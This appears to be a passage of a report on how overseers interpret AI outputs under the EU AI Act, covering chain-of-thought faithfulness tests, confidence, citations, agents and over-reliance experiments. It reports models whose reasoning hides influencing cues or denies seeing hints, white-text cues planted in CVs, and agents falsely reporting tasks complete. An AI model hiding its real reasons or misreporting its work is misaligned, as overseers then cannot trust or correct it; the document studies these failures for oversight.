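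Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. He used 498 questions, some at the level of university exams and some at graduate level in science. The text cues changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning mentioned the cue in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not do clearly better. The kind of cue also mattered:

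| Cue in the prompt | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning mentioned it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer is correct | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question's data contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

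The models' reasoning mostly mentioned cues that looked like cheating. It least often mentioned an earlier answer or an expert's opinion, the influences most likely to arise when a recruiter uses a hiring tool. For example, the recruiter may rerun a ranking in the same conversation or mention that a manager liked an applicant.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of mentioning a cue. He also used two automatic methods to judge the same cases. They gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, and rates of 68.3% and 98.9% for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. A provider that quotes a faithfulness rate therefore has to say which cues it used and who or what judged the responses.

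Reasoning models mention the cues that influence their answers more often than earlier models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that ordinary language models rarely mentioned them. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question and then gave an answer based on one.

Applicants can also plant cues. Punzi and colleagues list "white-fonting" as a threat to a hiring system: a CV contains white text on a white background, which the software reads but a person doesn't see. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared cues in the user's message with the same cues in material returned by a tool, such as the contents of a file. Across 15 models, whether the reasoning mentioned a cue depended on where the cue was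 and how directly it stated the preference. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, longer reasoning made mentions more frequent in every condition but didn't remove either difference. A provider that tests only with cues in the recruiter's message can't assume that the result holds for cues in the CVs.

The test covers only influences that a researcher thought of and planted. Reasoning that leaves out a planted cue is unfaithful, but reasoning that mentions it may still omit another influence, such as the order of the CVs.

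### The part that the recruiter sees

Many tools display only the final answer and hide the reasoning before it. Young searched both for words that referred to the cue, such as "professor" or "grader". This is a cruder measure than his main one, but it allows a comparison. On average, the reasoning contained such words in about 87.5% of influenced cases and the final answer in about 28.6%:

| Model | In the reasoning | In the final answer |
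|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and GPT-OSS-120B had the most faithful reasoning in the main test, but a recruiter who saw only their final answers would almost never have learned of the cue. Choosing a model for its faithful reasoning therefore doesn't help the overseer if the provider hides that reasoning.

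Suppose an improper influence affects 100 of 1,000 rankings, and Young's averages apply. The reasoning reveals the influence in about 88 of the 100, so 12 of the remaining 912 rankings are affected, or 1.3%. The final answers reveal it in only about 29, which leaves 71 affected rankings among 971, or 7.3%. A recruiter who reads only the answers and finds nothing wrong has therefore reduced the risk only from 10% to 7.3%. The real figures for hiring could be worse, because a model can easily mention an exam cue but may never mention an influence such as an applicant's foreign name.

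Reading the reasoning is still useful, because a bad reason in it gives the recruiter good grounds for rejecting a ranking. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, similarly argue that reasoning can be informative for monitoring even when it isn't a perfect record. But the recruiter can't treat an unobjectionable explanation as proof that the ranking is sound.

A tool can avoid this problem for part of the task. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into program code and let ordinary software run it, so the code is the explanation of the result. A hiring tool could use a language model to extract a few facts from each CV, such as years of experience and a required licence, and then use ordinary software to apply a published points rule. The recruiter could check the points as easily as the sum in the credit example. The method fails for judgements that nobody can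 write as a rule, such as whether a portfolio shows good taste. The model can also make mistakes when extracting facts, so the recruiter needs a way to check each one.

### Stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence, as in "I am 90% confident that B is the best candidate". This statement is generated text, like the reasons, and the confidence needs calibrating like any other score. Kadavath and colleagues found that language models can to a considerable extent predict whether they will answer a question correctly, so a stated confidence may be informative. But "the best candidate" is as hard to check as "suitability", so the provider will learn more from confidence in narrower claims, such as whether the applicant holds a certain certificate.

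Some of these claims depend on knowledge that isn't in the CV, such as what a little-known employer does or whether a foreign diploma is equivalent to a local one. An ideal tool would indicate when it lacks this knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports how often current models guess instead, on a test of factual questions from many fields. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%.

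These are shares of the questions that a model does not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 24, and declines the remaining 16. The recruiter then sees 84 answers, of which 24, or 29%, are wrong, and the wording of the wrong answers may not distinguish them from the correct ones.

A knowledgeable model can still guess a lot, as GPT-6.2 Astra did despite having the second-highest accuracy on the same test. The rate can change quickly from one version to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the test may have changed slightly since. A provider that switches to a newer model therefore can't reuse what it told deployers about the old one.

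### Agreement across repeated answers

The tool can ask for the ranking ten times and count how often B comes first, instead of asking the model how sure it is. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the ranking tends to vary when candidates are close. If B comes first six times out of ten, the recruiter should treat B and C as about equal, even if all ten explanations sound certain. Punzi and colleagues ask providers how they tell deployers that the difference between two candidates' scores isn't statistically significant, and repeating the ranking is one way to check whether it is.

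High agreement is harder to interpret. If developers turn the randomness off, as Young did to make his results reproducible, all ten runs will give practically the same answer. Even with randomness, all ten runs start from the same prompt, so any flaw in it affects them all. Suppose B wins nine times out of ten when her CV is at the top of the file, but five times out of ten when the tool shuffles the CVs before each run. The first result mostly reflected the order of the CVs rather than confidence in B. A provider that displays agreement should therefore vary, between runs, details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the files, and should not label "9 out of 10" as a 90% chance of being right.

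### Quotations from the file

A tool can link each reason to the passage of the CV that supports it. If one stated reason is that B has managed larger teams, the recruiter can click on it and see the line "led a team of 14 engineers, 2021 to 2025". An overseer can verify these links more easily than anything else a language model can add to an output, because the evidence lies outside the model.

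The provider can use ordinary software to search the CV for the exact words of each quotation and remove any quotation that isn't there. Deciding whether a quotation supports the claim takes more judgement. If the explanation claims "five years of Python" and quotes the line "Python course, five months", the quotation is genuine but the claim is false, and the recruiter will notice only by reading the quotation. The quotation should also come from the document that the applicant sent, because a quotation from the facts that the system extracted would repeat any extraction error and appear to confirm it.

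Correct quotations still don't make an explanation faithful. B's CV does contain the line about 14 engineers, but the model may have ranked her first because of her place in the file. The model can also quote selectively. C may have led 30 people, and a recruiter who checks every quotation about B won't see that. Such an omission is easier to spot if the tool quotes the relevant passages for both candidates or states that it found none. Quotations can therefore show that there are good reasons for a ranking, which may be all the recruiter needs to approve it, but not that the tool would apply the same reasons to the next applicant.

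### The recruitment toolkit

Providers of hiring tools can use a checklist for these problems. Punzi and colleagues, who include staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, broke Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its annex on technical documentation into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions about them. They assume a provider that builds its system on a *general-purpose AI model*, a model that can do many kinds of task, from another company. For point (c), they ask four main questions:

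- Which information and tools, such as feature importance, counterfactuals or examples, help overseers interpret the outputs?
- How do overseers learn to read outputs and explanations correctly?
- Does another company's general-purpose model generate the explanations, and if so, how does the provider deal with the risk that they are unreliable?
- Which other explanation methods could the provider use?

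The third question treats written reasons as a source of risk, which fits the results of the hint test. A more demanding question, under Article 13, is whether the information the system gives about itself accurately reflects the process that generated the output, and how the provider verifies this. The toolkit sets no pass mark and has not yet been tested with companies that run such a system. But a provider that can answer only that the model explains itself will see from these questions that it has no evidence the explanations are accurate.

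The toolkit also suggests evidence that a provider can collect without looking inside the model. In an *ablation test*, the provider removes one item from a CV and runs the scoring again. If B's score falls from 82 to 61 without the line about the team, that line affected the score. If it stays at 82, the sentence "because she has managed larger teams" does not explain the score. A tool could run this test automatically for every stated reason before showing the explanation to the recruiter.

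### Models bought from another company

A provider cannot find out some things about a general-purpose model by testing it. The Act requires the company that makes the model to give the businesses that build on it a high-level description of the model, its development and the origin of its data. Punzi and colleagues point out that only the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive the fuller documentation, which includes the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. Trade secrets can limit the information further. The EU's code of practice for such models includes a standard documentation form, but signing the code is voluntary and the form has largely the same limits.

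The provider of the hiring tool may therefore not know whether the model saw many CVs in training, or whether training rewarded explanations people liked over accurate ones. If the model is closed, meaning it runs only on its maker's computers, the provider also can't calculate attributions from the model's internal numbers. This is possible with an open model, although Punzi and colleagues note that even open models remain hard to understand. The maker may also update the model without the provider's control, in which case the earlier ablation and hint tests were run on a version no longer in use.

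The provider is still responsible for the hiring system's compliance, whatever the model's maker has disclosed. Article 25(4) is meant to help the provider comply by requiring a written agreement between the two on the necessary information, technical access and assistance. The AI Office may recommend standard terms for these agreements but has not yet published any, so a small provider has to negotiate its own terms with a much larger company. The provider would benefit from asking for access to the model's full reasoning, notice before updates and the option to stay on a fixed version.

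### Outputs of agents

All the tools described so far are for interpreting a single output. An *AI agent* takes many actions on its own to pursue a goal. In recruitment, it might search for candidates, write to them, answer questions, arrange interviews and send refusals, with a recruiter checking in occasionally. The Act counts content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, so each message, each refusal and the final shortlist is an output.

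Interpreting an AI agent's outputs one at a time can miss how it fails. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found popular drinks and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and ended the month with a loss. They stress that the failure didn't lie in any single wrong output. They argue that the Act's oversight rules fit such systems poorly because the rules assume that a system's behaviour stays fairly stable and that its effects pass through human users.

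Suppose a recruiting agent invites the first suitable applicants who reply to its message. Each invitation has a good reason. After a month, it has invited 20 of 60 suitable applicants with office jobs (33%) and 4 of 40 who work shifts and reply later (10%). A recruiter could read the explanations for all 100 decisions and find no fault in them, and would see the problem only by comparing the two rates.

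In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) move part of the overseer's work to before the agent starts. The person responsible writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations count and when it must hand a case back. Baum, Kiener and colleagues call this document the normative agenda and require it to be *articulable*. This means it can be expressed as reasons that can outweigh one another, such as "reply quickly, but not at the expense of people with irregular hours", and not only as a closed list of rules or a target number. The requirement applies to people's instructions and doesn't oblige the agent to put its own plans into words.

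Baum and colleagues ask that an agent's *trajectory*, the whole course of its actions, be inspectable against the agenda. The system must keep enough material on each action to reconstruct how it relates to the agenda, and must let the overseer combine many actions to see patterns. A million justifications that no person can read would not meet this requirement. They derive it from point (a) of Article 14(4), which covers monitoring and unexpected performance. It is an equally good reading of point (c) for agents, since an overseer who knows the reason for every refusal but not the pattern has not correctly interpreted what the system did.

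Baum and colleagues' proposal assumes that some AI systems can be faithfully explained by the reasons to which they respond. The hint test gives reason not to assume this of an agent built on a language model, because its justifications may leave out what influenced its actions. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed that it wasn't. An interpretation tool for agents should therefore base its record on what the surrounding software logs, such as the messages sent, the files opened and the applicants refused, and display the agent's own account separately. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using agents for high-risk tasks if no available system can meet their requirements. They leave open whether Article 14 demands the same, because under paragraph 3 the answer depends on the system.

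## How explanations change overseers' decisions

An interpretation tool can describe a model faithfully without improving the overseer's decisions. Researchers study its effect by having people decide cases with and without the tool while some of the system's advice is wrong. Their findings depend partly on which outcomes they measure.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define over-reliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong predictions that a person accepts. Under-reliance is the percentage of correct predictions that a person rejects:

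over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = correct recommendations rejected / all correct recommendations

Suppose a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the system recommends the right answer in 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
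| Right decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |

The officer's accuracy is 80% with or without explanations, the same as if the officer followed every recommendation without reading it. But the officer catches only 4 of the system's 20 errors with explanations, compared with 10 without them. A bank that measured only accuracy would not notice this difference.

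The same change in behaviour can raise or lower the accuracy of decisions, depending on how often the system is right. If the system were right in 90 of 100 cases and the officer's rates stayed the same, explanations would raise accuracy from about 84% to 87.5%. If it were right in only 60, they would lower accuracy from 72.5% to 65%. Experiments with a very accurate system therefore tend to show a benefit from explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case because participants saw only correct advice, so agreeing every time was the best strategy and over-reliance could not occur.

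The simple rates also blame the system for mistakes that people would have made alone. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures for this design. The *switch fraction* is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. The *weight of advice* measures how far people move towards the AI's answer when the answer is a number:

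weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

An officer who first estimates a 20% risk, sees the system's 54% and settles on 37% has moved 17 of the 34 percentage points towards the system's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice doesn't show whether the change was wise, so researchers have to calculate it separately for correct and wrong advice.

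### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In many early experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it more often improved their results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead paired 1,626 people recruited online with AI systems about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

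Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted passages for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. One version explained only the AI's answer, another also explained its second choice, and a third included the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. Explanations generally raised accuracy when the AI was right and, for beer reviews and LSAT questions, lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to most people.

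*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations in ordinary sentences. Explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in the two comparisons, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

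### Heat maps and biased advice

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes of patients' acute respiratory failure.

Each clinician assessed two cases without AI and six with it. A reasonably accurate model gave advice on three of the six, and a deliberately biased one gave advice on the other three. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which highlighted signs of age such as low bone density for that model.

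| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased AI advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy from 73% to about 62%, or about 64% when heat maps accompanied the advice. The small difference with heat maps could be due to chance, although the data can't exclude a benefit of up to about 7 points. In one case, the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient didn't have.

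According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. Clinicians will see a bright patch on the collarbone as a warning only if they know that the patch should be on the lung and that the model may have learned to recognise age. A clinician who knows that heat maps are usually imprecise could dismiss the patch.

Heat maps have also added little to accurate AI advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a gradient-based map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on clinicians is weak.

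### How plausible explanations create misplaced trust

Overseers who can't see inside a model tend to compare its explanation with their own idea of good reasons. An unfaithful explanation passes this check if its reasons are sensible. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) demonstrated this with US bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial.

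Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider prior jail time and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use. They produced three explanations of the model, each a set of simple rules that matched between 97.3% and 98.9% of its predictions.

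Such a match is possible because, as in Rudin's COMPAS example, the rules can use inputs correlated with the missing ones.

Of the 47 students, 41 then saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to put it into use:

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
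| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is very large. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent this gap. Most students rejected the same model when they saw race and gender in its rules, so they were paying attention. But they were judging the listed reasons and had no way to know that the model used others.

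Written explanations can have the same effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only genuine or only unfaithful explanations found language models' answers equally trustworthy. Higher trust is therefore poor evidence that a tool works. The review of medical imaging describes a study with 118 people in which counterfactual images outscored two attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But these scores record people's impressions, and impressions also favoured the misleading explanation of the bail model.

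Lakkaraju and Bastani also let the six remaining students explore the model with a tool that could answer questions such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result supports the case for letting overseers change entries and see the new score.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of accepting it, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of unaided people in pilot tests.

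The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The path made no difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 × 10 cells) or medium ones (25 × 25), but reduced it in large mazes (50 × 50), where finding the exit without help takes a lot of work.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, left, up" contained the same information as the highlighted path but were laborious to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference between giving people these directions and giving them no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

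Some of the tools described earlier, such as the itemised sum next to A's file and the links from stated reasons to lines in a CV, are about as easy to check. A SHAP chart is harder to check, like the written directions, because the officer can't compare its numbers with anything in the file.

A suggested path through a maze is provably wrong if it crosses a wall, but nothing in A's file proves that A will repay. An explanation can make it easy to discover a wrong entry or a missing fact, but it can't reveal in advance that a reasonable prediction will turn out wrong. In the example with 20 wrong recommendations, explanations could help the officer only with those that showed visible signs of a mistake.

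### Deciding before seeing the advice

A deployer can also change when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the answers of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

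Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to click a button, record their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them. Doctors call such measures, which are designed to make people think first, *cognitive forcing*.

| Share of people who did this when the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
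| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did much better when the AI was wrong. Across all questions, participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% without it and 42% with no AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that forcing also made people follow correct suggestions less often. They add that participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests that a bank shouldn't choose between two screens by asking its officers which they prefer.

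Everyone who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation, so the experiment doesn't measure what explanations add. But it shows that people often follow a wrong suggestion even when they could easily check it. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. People could have found the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph, yet those who saw everything at once followed the wrong suggestion 64% of the time.

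### Arguments and citations from language models

Palod and colleagues tested explanations on recent high school graduates, who judged whether a language model's answers to entrance exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. Most participants couldn't check the explanations because the questions were too hard for them. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people.

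Palod and colleagues measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The over-reliance rates below follow from the accuracy figures they report:

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 44% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 42% |
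| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 41% |

The two measures rank the groups differently. People who saw only the answer had the highest false trust, although they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read an argument for the answer. Their false trust was high because they also rejected many correct answers. A provider that reports "trust errors" therefore has to state the numerator and denominator it used.

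Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing people arguments for and against an answer really improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Over-reliance was lowest among people who saw these arguments, but people who read the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%). With 25 people per group, differences of a few points may be chance. People in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

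The results are much better when people can check the reasoning themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested explanations on LSAT questions, which contain all the information needed to answer them. With explanations written by a language model, people agreed with 89.2% of the correct predictions, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the prediction. When the prediction was wrong, they found the right answer in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5%, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so people who read the explanations did better than they would have by always agreeing with it.

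Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, but their explanations made people do worse when the AI was wrong. One member of the team wrote a supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length. This may account for the result, because such arguments give readers few signs of a mistake, whereas a language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain a visible gap.

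An explanation can help even when both the person and the AI are wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. When their first judgement and the AI's prediction were both wrong, they moved towards the right answer after seeing the explanation.

Professionals also use language models that cite their sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested one with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who made 736 decisions on exam-style questions. Each physician answered alone, read the system's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the system's answer and sources, they changed 110 wrong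 answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Whether physicians changed their minds depended strongly on how they judged the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the system's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

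When a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Their behaviour was reasonable, because on the questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when most did not. But a cue that is usually right still misleads people when it is wrong, and nothing on the screen identifies those cases.

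Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference in the table. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the cited passages more generously. There were also only 48 cases in which the physician was right and the system wrong. The answers came from Llama 4 Scout, a model well behind the strongest ones. A better model would give physicians fewer wrong answers to catch, but the study can't show whether they would catch a larger or smaller share.

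### Prediction sets and similar cases

Some tools show people how far to trust an output without explaining it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial of the sets of possible answers described earlier. The trial compared conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, with sets of a constant size. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. Both kinds of set contained the right answer equally often, so the advantage probably came from the varying size, which shows people which cases are difficult.

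The trial measured accuracy across all questions and the time people took. Neither figure shows what people do when the right answer is missing from the set, which is when over-reliance would do harm. Hullman and colleagues' doubt about how much such sets help people decide therefore still applies to an overseer whose main job is to catch errors.

Numerical confidence scores have a similar limit. Palod and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which such scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. Even a calibrated score doesn't show which individual cases the system got wrong.

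Showing people similar cases has worked better than showing them attributions in at least one comparison. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people without special expertise predicted a person's income from a table of facts or classified short biographies. Similar cases were the only explanations that improved overall accuracy in either task. On the income task, people who were shown which inputs most influenced the model did worse than the control group. Similar cases may help more because they come with known outcomes, which give people some evidence about the answer, whereas an attribution only describes the model.

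### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which makes studies with different scales comparable. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

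Neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Which of them was better at the task alone made a large difference. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. The likely reason is that people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the AI. An explanation doesn't give a loan officer that knowledge, which is one reason the Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers.

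The same team now runs an analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. The October 2026 version of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35). This time, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

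This may not contradict the earlier result. Explanations that merely make people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy whenever the AI is clearly better than they are, as with the system that was right in 90 of 100 cases. In *AutoAnalysis*, the gains over unaided people were largest when the AI was better at the task than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues also stress that these comparisons are exploratory and don't establish causes, since experiments with explanations may differ from those without in many ways. Their analysis leaves out simple predictive models like the credit model.

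### What the helpful explanations have in common

Three conditions explain much of the disagreement between the experiments, though not all of it.

The most important factor is whether people can compare the explanation with something they can see. They could do this with the highlighted path in the maze and the reasoning about an LSAT question, but not with exam answers that were too difficult for them or the rules that supposedly described the bail model. The clinicians could see that the bright areas were in the wrong place, but had to work out for themselves what that implied about the model.

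To help overseers catch errors, an explanation must also look wrong when the output is wrong. In the mazes, for example, every wrong suggestion had a path through a wall. Explanations written to sound equally good for right and wrong answers don't help overseers tell them apart. A provider can check its tool by collecting cases in which its system was wrong and reading the explanations the tool gave for them.

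Finally, people need a reason and enough time to check. A larger bonus reduced over-reliance in the mazes, and thinking first reduced it in the meal experiment. Most participants were online workers who lost a few cents when they were wrong. A radiologist has far more at stake but also hundreds of scans to read, so over-reliance in a hospital could be higher or lower than in these experiments.

An explanation of A's score can meet the first condition but only part of the second. The officer will find a clerical error by comparing the entries with bank statements, but this comparison will not reveal an overestimated risk.

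### Validation instead of explanations

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that explainable AI offers medicine false hope because current methods can't assure a doctor that an individual output is correct. Doctors who see a heat map, for example, tend to assume that the model responded to the sign they would have looked for themselves.

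They recommended thorough validation as a more direct route to safe systems, meaning tests of accuracy on new data from the same hospital and from others. They compared this with drugs that doctors prescribe because trials show they work, although nobody fully understands how. They thought explanations could help find faults during development and audits, but warned against requiring them for every clinical system.

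Several later results support them. Heat maps did not protect clinicians from biased advice or significantly improve the neurosurgeons' accuracy. Bansal and colleagues found that a confidence score worked as well as an explanation, and calibrating a score is a form of validation.

One objection to relying on validation is that it can miss a fault that is also in the test data. A test on the hospital records would have counted the pneumonia model as correct when it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers on the Michigan study, gives the example of doctors underdiagnosing heart failure in women. A model that repeated their mistake would score well against their diagnoses. The bail model was right on 83% of held-out cases, but that figure did not reveal its use of race and gender, which the law students objected to.

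Most of this is compatible with the view of Ghassemi and colleagues, who leave explanations a role in examining a model before anyone uses it on patients. Researchers spotted the asthma pattern at that stage, by reading a model's rules and graphs. The University of Michigan study suggests that a doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to spot such a pattern.

A stronger reply is that an explanation can help the officer find a clerical error in A's file. Validation can't reveal such an error because it describes how a system performs on average. The objection that explanations can't prove that an output is right doesn't apply here, because the explanation only has to direct the officer to facts that the officer can verify.

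Under the AI Act, a provider can't substitute explanations for validation, because Article 13 requires accuracy figures. But it can apply Ghassemi and colleagues' standard to its interpretation tool. If a hospital system's heat map is supposed to help radiologists catch errors, the provider can give radiologists a set of scans, including some the system misread, and count how many errors they catch with and without the map.

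## Testing an interpretation tool and documenting the result

If radiologists catch no more errors with a heat map than without it, the map may misrepresent the model, the radiologists may misread an accurate map, or they may read it correctly but find no sign of the error in it. A provider can't tell which from the number of errors caught, but it can learn what to repair by checking each possibility separately. It should start with the checks that need only the model and a computer, because a tool that fails those isn't worth testing with radiologists.

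### A claim that can fail

Nobody can test a chart headed "Reasons for this score", because no result would contradict the heading. The provider has to write down a claim specific enough to be false, for a stated version of the model:

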